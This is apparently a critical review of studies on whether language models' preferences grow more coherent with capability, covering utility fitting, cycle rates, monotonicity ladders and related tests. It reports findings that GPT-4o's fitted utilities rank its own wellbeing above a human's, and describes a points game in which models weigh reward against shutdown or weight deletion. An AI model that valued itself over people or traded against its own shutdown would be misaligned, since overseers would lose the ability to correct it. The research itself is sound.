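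The appendix lists only instruction-tuned models. Without a base model for comparison, the study can't show whether coherence comes from pretraining or from later training. Developers may also have put more work into post-training their most capable models, in which case MMLU scores would partly track that work.

In one experiment, the researchers did train a model further, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions left out of the training. Post-training can therefore change which outcomes a model prefers, but the researchers didn't report whether it also changed how coherent the preferences were.

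The list contains no dedicated reasoning model, and the prompt asked for only "A" or "B", so the forced-choice trends are based on answers given without any written reasoning. Nearly all the results also come from models in their default character, apart from an analysis of political views in which one model imitated US politicians.

Mazeika and colleagues raise another problem in the conference version. Their prompt doesn't specify the current state of the world, so each model has to assume one. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little value to an outcome in which cancer has been cured. They report little distortion from this in practice. Any distortion would affect comparisons of different models' values more than coherence, since a model can rank outcomes consistently even if its assumptions about the world are wrong.

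### The robustness checks

A model's utilities could depend on incidental features of the prompt. To check this, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos and odd capitalisation, and reworded the question. They also replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". In another test, they placed questions after long, unrelated material about fixing software and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as that material grew longer. For each kind of change, they fitted utilities to each version of the questions and correlated the results. They report that these correlations were high throughout, but that correlations with randomly generated utilities were not. The utilities were somewhat more sensitive to the number of answers per question than to the temperature.

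These checks are good evidence that the rankings hold across more than one wording of the question. However, they covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from the same developer and are both in the top third of the 21 models by MMLU score. The trend depends just as much on the low-scoring models. If a different wording made a weak model's choices more consistent, the gap between weak and strong models would shrink, and the study doesn't test for this.

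As with temperature, stable utilities across wordings don't guarantee stable coherence scores. Many pairs of options with similar utilities can swap order when the wording changes, even if money still ranks above coffee mugs and asteroid impacts still rank last.

### From a good fit to a "value system"

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from these results that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They reason that a utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, so a model whose preferences fit such a function has a way to evaluate states of the world. An appendix to the conference version describes utilities as a coordinate system for whatever values an agent has, and distinguishes them from utilitarianism.

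In that sense, a value system is little more than a consistent ranking, and the data are reasonably good evidence that the most capable models have one. But the researchers also use the term to mean something stronger. In a diagram in the conference version, they contrast the view that AI outputs reflect biased training data with their finding that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values". The Center for AI Safety draws the same contrast in its summary in *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter.

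In the paper's most striking results, GPT-4o's fitted utilities imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This pattern is ugly even if the utilities only summarise the model's answers, but it is a safety problem if they guide what the model does.

The conference version varies in how strongly it states its claims. Mazeika and colleagues kept the abstract's wording about value systems, but dropped "genuine" from "genuine internal utilities" in the conclusion. Elsewhere, they added a sentence saying that their work establishes for the first time that language models have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense.

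*Incoherent Values?* objects that philosophers often see little significance in such representations, because fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is so easy that the fit reveals little about the chooser. It cites Isaacs's *Duty and knowledge* (2014), a paper from a debate about whether duty-based ethics can use expected-utility theory.

As a statistical point, this is wrong for the best models in the study. The conference version explains that random choices over many outcomes are very unlikely to be even roughly transitive, and it reports that a utility function fitted to coin flips predicted only 50.3% of held-out choices. The researchers also fitted 1,000 parameters to 8,965 pairs and tested the result on other pairs. The utility function fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92% of the held-out ones, so there is some regularity in those choices.

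The objection is stronger as a point about what kind of regularity this is. A held-out pair is a new combination of two familiar outcomes, each of which the researchers have already compared with dozens of others. Those comparisons may predict the answer well and still be useless for predicting preferences about a new outcome. *Incoherent Values?* therefore uses its ladders of weaker and stronger versions to check whether preferences extend to new cases.

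Coin flips are also a weak baseline. Comparing the models with simple rules, such as always picking the more pleasant-sounding sentence, would have tested the stronger claim better. A model that followed this rule would produce few cycles and fit a utility function well. Its ranking would stay much the same if the sentences were translated into French or Korean, and a linear probe could probably find a sentence's tone in its activations. The lottery results are harder to explain this way, because tone doesn't guarantee that an even chance of two prizes will rank halfway between them.

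Some decision theorists would not infer internal values from the fit, however good it is. Lazar, a co-author of *Incoherent Values?*, describes in *Duty and Doubt* a school of thought that treats an agent's preferences between gambles as the only real psychological phenomenon, with utilities constructed from them using a theorem. On this view, GPT-4o's higher utility for the apartment doesn't explain why it chose the apartment over the horse, since the utility is only a record of such choices.

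Mazeika and colleagues' best evidence against this reading comes from the probes and the free-text answers, which don't come from the forced choices alone. Both show that the fitted utilities correlate with something else about the model. To show that the utilities cause the choices, researchers would have to change the internal representation that a probe detects and see whether the model's choices change to match. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't do this, because it trained the model directly on answers to forced choices.

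## Repeating the comparison with other tasks and newer models

Mazeika and colleagues found their trends using one list of hypothetical outcomes, one exam as the measure of capability, and models from 2024 or earlier. *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) asks 20 newer models from ten providers to choose between tasks that they then have to start, and compares the results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Again, the more capable models had more decisive preferences and less often chose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

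The models' index scores run from 12 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers replaced MMLU with this index because many of these models score so close to MMLU's maximum that it hardly separates them. The six lowest-scoring models in this sample all answer without reasoning first, while the six highest-scoring can all reason, so a trend with capability could partly be an effect of reasoning.

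### Choosing a task and then doing it

In one experiment, the model reads two questions, names the one it would prefer to answer, and answers it. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. They added 20 "leisure" questions, such as what is so special about fungi. To create these, they let models write essays about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would prompt similar essays.

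In another experiment, the options come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments from 44 occupations. The study uses 20 assignments from each of nine sectors. The model has to do the assignment it picks, so the researchers call the results revealed rather than stated preferences. To save money, they stop the model after 300 tokens, but it isn't told this before it chooses.

The researchers numbered the items in each category from 1 to 20 and compared only items with the same number. The ten categories of questions gave 45 pairs for each number, or 900 in all, and the nine sectors of assignments gave 36, or 720 in all. Each model apparently saw each pair once, in random order. There are therefore 2,400 sets of three questions and 1,680 sets of three assignments in which a model could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

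The study also reports preference strength, another name for decisiveness, calculated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model with position bias removed. If a language model's answers contained no cycles, the best-fitting scores would move apart without limit, so the researchers penalize large scores, which affects how high preference strength can go. Cycles bring the fitted scores closer together, so a language model with many cycles will also tend to have low preference strength. The cycle and strength measures come from the same answers, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

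On the Quora questions, models that scored higher on the Intelligence Index tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of cycle probability) and stronger preferences (0.51). On the GDPval assignments, higher-scoring models also tended to have stronger preferences (0.55) and fewer cycles. However, the trend in cycles was weaker on every other capability measure the researchers tried, and it shrank when they left out models with a strong position bias.

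A low cycle probability on the Quora test may show only that a model has strong preferences between broad categories of question. Each set of three questions that the study checks for a cycle comes from three different categories, so a model that always followed one ranking of the ten categories would never produce a cycle, however it judged the individual questions. Nearly every model likes the leisure questions best. If a model always picked the leisure question when there was one and otherwise picked at random, its cycle probability would be 17.5% instead of the 25% expected from random answers, because 30% of the sets contain a leisure question.

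The study's remaining forced-choice experiment measures the strength of a single preference. A model chooses between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and completes the one it picks. Some tasks are tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others are creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models tended to pick the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the output. This gap grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and a less certain 0.58 among the nine that never do. That fits with more capable models having more definite preferences, but it doesn't show whether those preferences are consistent with one another.

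The study also bears on Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' utilities become more alike. If weak models had the same ranking as strong ones with more noise added, a weak model should agree more with a strong model than with another weak one. But on GDPval, weak models tended to agree more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones. So weaker models seem to have somewhat different preferences from stronger ones, as well as being less coherent.

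### Changing the measure of capability

The researchers repeated the analysis with six other measures of capability. Two are LMArena scores, which come from people voting between two models' answers, and one of these adjusts for style. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and the Artificial Analysis Coding Index covers programming. The last measure is the model's release date.

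| Measure | Models | Quora cycles | Quora strength | GDPval cycles | GDPval strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 20 | −0.67 | 0.51 | – | 0.55 |
| LMArena | 20 | −0.70 | 0.76 | −0.48 | 0.58 |
| LMArena, style-adjusted | 20 | −0.74 | 0.81 | −0.55 | 0.58 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | 0.78 | −0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | −0.82 | 0.84 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | 0.55 | −0.62 | 0.56 |
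| Release date | 20 | −0.69 | 0.62 | −0.41 | 0.53 |

For GDPval cycles and the Intelligence Index, the study presents a graph and describes the trend as similar. All the other correlations have the expected sign. The index the researchers chose gives the lowest of the seven correlations for Quora strength, so they clearly didn't choose it to flatter their result.

This is still much less than seven replications, because every row uses the same answers and the measures rank the models in largely the same order. The Intelligence Index's rank correlations with the other measures range from 0.75 to 0.97. The highest figures in the table also come from the smallest sets of models, since Epoch has no scores for some models.

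The row for release date weakens the case that capability is the cause. On the Quora questions, a model's release date predicts its cycle probability about as well as its Intelligence Index score does. Developers changed a great deal about how they train models over this period, and any of those changes could have made choices more consistent. The researchers don't claim that any of the measures is the cause. They had no base models to compare and didn't test lotteries, so their study repeats Mazeika and colleagues' findings on decisiveness and cycles but not the one on expected utility.

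### Tests that most models nearly pass

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. Seven were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five were proprietary. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

The transitivity test uses sets of three portfolios in which a model prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, or the reverse in both cases. The score is the share of these sets in which the model's choice between the first and third is consistent with its other two choices. Random answers would score 0.5. The text of the paper gives a range of 0.957 to 1.000, but its results table lists Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.857.

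| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.48 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.10 |
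| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.04 |

All 12 models score perfectly on what Buchanan and Foster call monotonicity, which means preferring a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. This test is much easier than the strict monotonicity test with ladders of seven versions. In a third of the comparisons in the transitivity test for open models, one portfolio is also better on both counts, which helps explain the high scores.

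The larger Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models score higher on transitivity than the smaller ones from the same family, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size. Buchanan and Foster gave the open models only 180 sets of three portfolios, and not all of those counted, so the Llama models' scores of 0.994 and 1.000 differ by a single cycle. When the portfolios were presented in a compact table, the small Llama scored 1.000 and the large one 0.963. The larger Qwen3 scored higher than the smaller one in all three wordings they tried. The lowest score for any open model across those wordings was 0.890.

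Scores can differ more on two of the other tests. In one, a model chooses between two identical portfolios and scores 1 if it gives "A" and "B" equal probability. GPT-4o scores almost 0 because it nearly always picks the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs an investor nothing, since both letters stand for the same portfolio.

The test with an irrelevant third option adds a portfolio that is worse than both of the others, which shouldn't change the odds between them. If the odds change by a factor of $f$, in whichever direction makes $f$ at least 1, the score is

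$$\frac{2}{1+f}.$$

On this test, the larger model scores lower in the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o pairs. This may not mean that the larger models are less coherent, because the score also depends on the logit scale, which is how strongly a difference in value affects the model's logits. Suppose a model prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and the third option changes this to 2 to 1. Then $f$ is 1.5 and the score is 0.8. If every logit were four times as large, the odds would go from 81 to 1 down to 16 to 1, and the score would be 0.33. But the chance of choosing A over B would fall by only 5 percentage points, compared with 8 before.

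Buchanan and Foster's own training runs show the same problem. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk with target scales of 1, 2 and 4, and the scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. Scale can't explain all the differences between models, because GPT-4o has a lower scale than GPT-4o mini and still does worse. But a lower score on this test alone is poor evidence that larger models are less coherent.

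Scores for utility-model fit also crowd near the maximum. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven instruction-tuned models to prepare for an experiment on whether preferred outcomes motivate better work. They ran the language models with reasoning off and the temperature at 0, and used the same kind of Thurstonian model as Mazeika and colleagues. They fitted each list of 136 to 168 outcomes separately and held out 5% of the pairs to test the fit.

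| Model | Religions | Animals | Countries | Policies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.976 | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.977 | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.983 | 0.959 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.983 | 0.949 | 0.952 | 0.928 | 0.953 |
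| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.993 | 0.955 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.956 |

Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scores slightly above the far larger DeepSeek V3.2. In this study, mean scores varied more across the four lists than across the models. The list means span 0.065, from 0.921 for policies to 0.986 for religions, while the model means span 0.022.

Each outcome in the lists of religions, animals and countries combines a group with a number of lives saved, such as 60 giant pandas. Within each group, the models rank outcomes almost perfectly by number. For all seven models, the three highest-ranked outcomes in the religion list save 1,000 people each, and the three lowest save one person each. A utility function can therefore predict many of these choices just by assigning higher utility to saving more lives.

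### What a ceiling does to a trend

The flat results for portfolios and lives saved are weak evidence against a trend, because most models score near the maximum on these tests, which could hide a real difference between them. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. For example, if two models both prefer to save more lives, but one ranks government policies consistently and the other picks policies at random, a test of only the lives-saved preference would give both nearly full marks.

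These results count against the idea that a model has to be very large to have coherent preferences. A utility function can predict more than 90% of a 9-billion-parameter 2026 model's choices over a hundred or more outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' 92.0% for GPT-4o came from a different list of outcomes and a different temperature, so we can't conclude from the two figures that the smaller model is more coherent.

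A ceiling can also weaken a correlation without any model getting worse. If coherence rises quickly among weak models and then levels off, adding strong models to the sample mostly adds data from the range where coherence barely changes. *AI Revealed Preferences* includes several weak models, so it has a better chance of detecting a rise than a study of recent models alone. Finding out whether the rise continues among the best models requires a separate estimate for them.

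The opposite mistake is to infer a trend from one unusual score. The transitivity scores in the portfolio study span 0.143 across all 12 models but only 0.043 without Claude Haiku 4.5, so a correlation between transitivity and capability would depend heavily on that model's position on the capability index.

Mazeika and colleagues and *AI Revealed Preferences* take the logarithm of cycle probability, which spreads out the scores of models with few cycles. A fall from 1% to 0.1% then counts as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. In the Quora experiment, though, 1% corresponds to 24 sets of three questions and 0.1% to two or three. Each pair of questions belongs to eight of these sets, so one odd answer can create several cycles and noticeably change a strong model's score.

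Harder questions are a better remedy. Buchanan and Foster checked how often the open models chose by position, giving the same letter after the two portfolios swapped places. The models never did this when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but they did it in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% of those designed to have nearly equal value. On the nearly equal pairs, the larger Llama chose by position more often than the smaller one (59% against 38%), while the larger Qwen3 did so less often (39% against 53%). Choosing by position between two equally good portfolios isn't necessarily incoherent, but easy pairs alone would not have revealed it.

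Newer models don't score near the maximum on every measure of coherence. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. Stricter scoring can also reveal differences that are hard to see with a lenient score. In *Incoherent Values?*, the models' win rates fit a rising series well, averaging 0.932 out of 1, but on average only 59.5% of the series were strictly monotonic.

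## Stricter tests that find no trend or a reversal

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether a model's preferences extend to improved versions of an outcome. A model that prefers a new medical treatment to a fall in poverty should also prefer a more effective version of the treatment to the same fall in poverty. Even strong models often broke this rule, and the largest of three models from one family was not the most consistent.

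### Making and checking the ladders

The researchers started from Mazeika and colleagues' 510 outcomes and kept those with a property that could improve by degrees. They removed whole categories, such as careers, films and legal rights for AIs. A legal right usually either exists or doesn't. The first screening left 181 outcomes, and a second removed another 35, including all 17 sums of money from $1 to $100 million, because these differ only in quantity. Sums of money are probably among the easiest outcomes to rank consistently, so the test is likely to be harder without them.

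After Claude Opus 4.6 had written the 146 ladders, human reviewers picked out 35 for revision. GPT-5.5 checked every ladder in three ways:

- It chose between every two versions in both orders, and had to agree with the intended order at least 95% of the time. 123 ladders passed.
- It ranked all seven versions from a shuffled list, and had to match the intended order exactly. 109 passed.
- It judged ten times, for each step up the ladder, whether the step cleanly improved the intended property. 124 passed.

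The last check was lenient. It dropped only the 22 ladders with strong evidence against most of their steps and kept 115 with inconclusive verdicts. GPT-5.5 clearly approved all six steps in only nine ladders, so at least 91 of the 100 ladders that passed all three checks contain a step it didn't clearly approve.

Still, the tested models mostly agreed with the intended order. When they chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, and no model fell below 90%. (The researchers didn't have this figure for the base model.)

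For the main test, each model gave about 420,000 answers comparing the versions with the 30 fixed statements.

### A curve that passes and a curve that fails

Suppose a ladder describes a medical treatment and the fixed statement is a 10% fall in global poverty. At temperature 0, a model usually gives the same letter in all ten repeats of a question, so the win rate for each version is usually 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the answers of two invented models.

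| Version of the treatment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P: wins out of 10, treatment listed first | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model P: wins out of 10, treatment listed second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Model P: win rate** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Q: wins out of 10, treatment listed first | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
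| Model Q: wins out of 10, treatment listed second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Model Q: win rate** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Model P passes because its win rate never falls, even though it picks whichever option comes first when the treatment is version 3 or 4. Model Q fails because it picks version 4 in both orders and version 5 in only one. The 20 trials amount to little more than two separate answers here, so one odd answer can cause a failure.

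Model Q does much better on the looser scores. Isotonic regression finds the closest series that never falls, which in this case replaces the 1 and the 0.5 with 0.75 each. The squared errors add up to 0.125, and the squared differences from the curve's average add up to 1.214, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{0.125}{1.214}=0.90.$$

The researchers fitted both a rising and a falling trend and kept the better fit, so the models' average $R^2$ of 0.93 doesn't by itself show that win rates move in the right direction. A separate test found a significant upward trend in 77.2% of the curves, but that figure is probably too high because the test counts ten near-identical answers as ten independent pieces of evidence.

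The researchers also tried to predict held-out choices from the version's place on the ladder and the fixed statement it was compared with. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random trial in which the model picked the version gets a higher prediction than a random trial in which it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The average AUC was 91.8%. It was still 66.4% after the researchers shuffled the places on the ladder, because some fixed statements are easier to beat than others. The real places therefore add about 25 percentage points.

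These results show that the models respond to improvements but do not keep to the exact order. Their answers are also far from random, since a curve would pass only about 3% of the time if a model chose each of the 14 distinct answers behind it by flipping a coin.

### Strict monotonicity and scale

The table shows the eight instruction-tuned models that the researchers tested without reasoning.

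| Model, without reasoning | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Held-out AUC | Better version picked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 0.853 | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 0.932 | 93.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 0.880 | 91.3% | 99.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | 0.916 | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.893 | 85.7% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 0.965 | 89.1% | 97.7% |
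| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.930 | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 0.957 | 94.2% | 98.6% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, strict monotonicity rose from Nano to Mini and then fell for the full model. Turning reasoning on raised all three models' scores, but Mini still scored highest. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored higher than all three GPT-5.4 models did without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the claim that coherence emerges with scale.

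The data are good evidence that a more capable model isn't always more coherent on this test, but weaker evidence that there is no trend. Three models would fall in rising order by chance one time in six, so a rise or a dip within one family is weak evidence either way. Among the five models from developers other than OpenAI, the three most capable all score above the two small ones. Scores could therefore rise with capability while something particular to OpenAI's models lowers theirs. It's also unclear how far the high scores reflect a finer sense of order, since a flat curve passes too, and Opus 4.6's average curve is nearly flat.

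The three GPT-5.4 models do show a steady rise in the last column. The full model is the best of the three at recognising the better of two versions, and it orders all the versions correctly in 70 of the 100 ladders, compared with 56 for Mini and 24 for Nano. So these models show a trend when they compare the versions directly, but not when they compare each version with something unrelated.

The researchers suggest that Mini scores higher than the full model because of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. They conjecture that distillation may give the small model more coherent values than the larger model has. The study doesn't test this and gives no details of how OpenAI trained either model. Nano's low score also counts against the idea if OpenAI distilled Nano too. A proper test would require training several small models of the same size on the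 same data, some with distillation and some without.

### Differences between kinds of outcome

Pass rates also depended on the subject. Without reasoning, the average was 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. Opus 4.6 passed 93% of the time on life and species but only 43% on religion.

Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, which are common in writing about religion and freedom. They argue that ordinary noise would have affected every category equally. But the final set contains only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. GPT-5.4's score of 7% on religion means two of 30 curves passed, and all 30 came from the same seven sentences. A single badly written ladder could produce that score. The categories with the most ladders, US politics with 29 and personal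 finances with 15, would support firmer conclusions.

### Why models can fail these tests and still have few cycles

A failed curve can contain a cycle. Suppose a model always picks version 4 of the treatment over the fall in poverty, the fall in poverty over version 5, and version 5 over version 4. Its other choices all fit the ladder, so it picks versions 6 and 7 over the fall in poverty, and the fall in poverty over versions 1 to 3. The seven versions and the fall in poverty make 56 sets of three, and only one of these is a cycle.

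A model whose curves all looked like this would score 0% on strict monotonicity and have a cycle rate of 1.8%. Mazeika and colleagues reported a cycle rate of about 2.5% for GPT-4o. They also drew their sets of three from a broad list of outcomes, most of which are further apart in value than neighbouring versions of one treatment.

Many failed curves contain no cycle of this kind. Model Q's win rate dropped from 1 to 0.5, so it did not pick the fall in poverty over version 5 in a majority of its answers. A researcher who counted cycles among majority choices would find none.

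Even a low rate of mistakes produces many failed curves. If drops were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, the average pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a drop in about 8% of steps. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, it would be about 14% of steps.

Combining answers can also hide inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. They varied the severity (six levels) and the order of presentation (two orders), which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

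In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin flips would do this about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices had some structure. But only eight sets had a ranking that the models followed at least 90% of the time for every pair. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented one.

When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, and those four rankings were nearly the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues averaged much less, pooling only the two orders, but a low cycle rate after pooling still doesn't show that a model is consistent within each order. Wasson and colleagues measured how coherent five models were and didn't test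 whether coherence changes with capability.

Chawla and colleagues found inconsistent choices even with the wording and order fixed. All seven open models they tested violated strong stochastic transitivity more than their model of random noise could explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Some of the violations could occur because choices are noisier for some options than for others.

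They also estimated how many separate rankings each model seemed to use. Gemma 4 31B's estimate was one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. The much smaller OLMo 3 7B's was one for the half-lives of isotopes and nearly five for city populations. These figures, too, are levels rather than trends, and they vary so much by task that seven models would be a poor basis for inferring a trend.

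A lenient test can also miss inconsistency. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices between gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Of 600 statistical tests, 11 found substantial evidence against transitivity, all in chat or instruct models and seven of them in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

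The ten models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Song and colleagues didn't fit a trend with size, and 11 violations would be too few to fit one. A model that answered at random would also pass, because even splits satisfy both conditions they tested. Their result therefore shows few clear cycles in these older models, but it doesn't show that the models had definite preferences.

Models can also form cycles when they judge quality, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The two newer models did worse than GPT-4o, but each of the three comes from a different developer, so this again compares separate models rather than showing a trend.

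### Trade-offs against points and between medical errors

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for consistent trade-offs in a simple game. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt includes an instruction to maximise points and a warning that picking 3 brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, a chance of having its weights deleted, or human oversight. The penalty ranges from 0 to 10. In a sixth version of the game, picking 2 earns free time instead.

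The researchers ran each of the 11 levels 50 times, for eight models and six kinds of cost or reward. A model that took the cost into account should pick 3 less often as the cost rises. They counted a model's choices as coherent if the change in them was large enough, statistically significant, and happened either smoothly or at a threshold, without reversing. Only five of the 48 combinations met this standard. Another 17 showed a weaker response, and 26 showed none.

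These 26 cases are poor evidence of incoherence. In 14 of them, the model's choices didn't change between levels. A model that always picks 3 because the prompt tells it to maximise points has a consistent policy. Gemini 1.5 Pro never changed its choices in any of the six games, which shows that it was indifferent to the penalties or obeyed the prompt, not that its preferences conflict.

Some of the 17 weaker responses may also be more coherent than the label suggests. How often GPT-4o made its usual choice varied by 90 percentage points as the restriction on its capabilities changed. This didn't count as coherent because the curve reversed at some point. With 50 answers per level, small reversals can easily happen by chance.

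Mikaelson and colleagues measure each model separately and do not relate the results to a capability index. The results across generations are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded significantly to the level of the cost or reward in all six games, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in none. GPT-4o also responded in all six, but its successor GPT-5 responded in only four. GPT-5's lower number does not show a reversal in coherence, because ignoring a cost can be coherent.

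Medical decisions allow a more direct test of whether choices fit expected utility. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models clinical cases and asked them separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral best explained each model's decisions.

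Suppose the fitted costs are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring, and the model puts the probability of disease at 30%. The expected cost is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the disease and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out. Both are higher than the 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer, and any other decision counts as inconsistent. This method uses each model's own beliefs, which Mazeika and colleagues' test with implicit lotteries may not have done.

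| Model | Decisions that fit, case alone | Decisions that fit, with the model's own probability added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The costs that models reported when asked matched between 24% and 60% of their decisions, far fewer than the fitted costs matched. But some of the fitted costs' scores are easy to achieve, because models given only the case almost always deferred in some clinical areas, and a very low cost for deferring is enough to explain that.

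Yamin and colleagues also measured a level rather than a trend, testing four configurations of three models. That level can depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included a number that GPT-5 had itself produced, GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose by 25 percentage points, more than the 21-point gap between the best and worst configurations without the number.

### Inverse scaling

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse. Buchanan and Foster's test with an irrelevant third option may show this, though its scores are hard to interpret because of the logit scale. The drop from GPT-5.4 Mini to the full model on the ladders is another possible case, but Nano scored much lower, so the family as a whole does not decline steadily with size.

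*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports a clearer reversal, though in the probabilities that models assign to statements and not in their preferences. If one statement implies another, as "Rex is a dog" implies "Rex is an animal", a consistent model should consider the second at least as probable as the first. The study tested single implications and chains of them across models of different sizes in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The smallest model was the most consistent in every family. The largest was the least consistent in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and in Qwen3 the second largest was slightly less consistent than the largest.

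This study tests for a trend by comparing model sizes within each family. On average, larger models gave the broader statements lower probabilities than smaller models did. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, larger models also gave the narrower statements higher probabilities.

One possible reason is that larger models are better at predicting what people write. People who know that Rex is a dog rarely write that he is an animal, so a good predictor of text may give "Rex is an animal" a low probability even though it must be true. This explanation wouldn't directly apply to forced choices, where the model gives probabilities to the letters "A" and "B" rather than to the sentences.

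## Checking whether more decisive answers explain the trend

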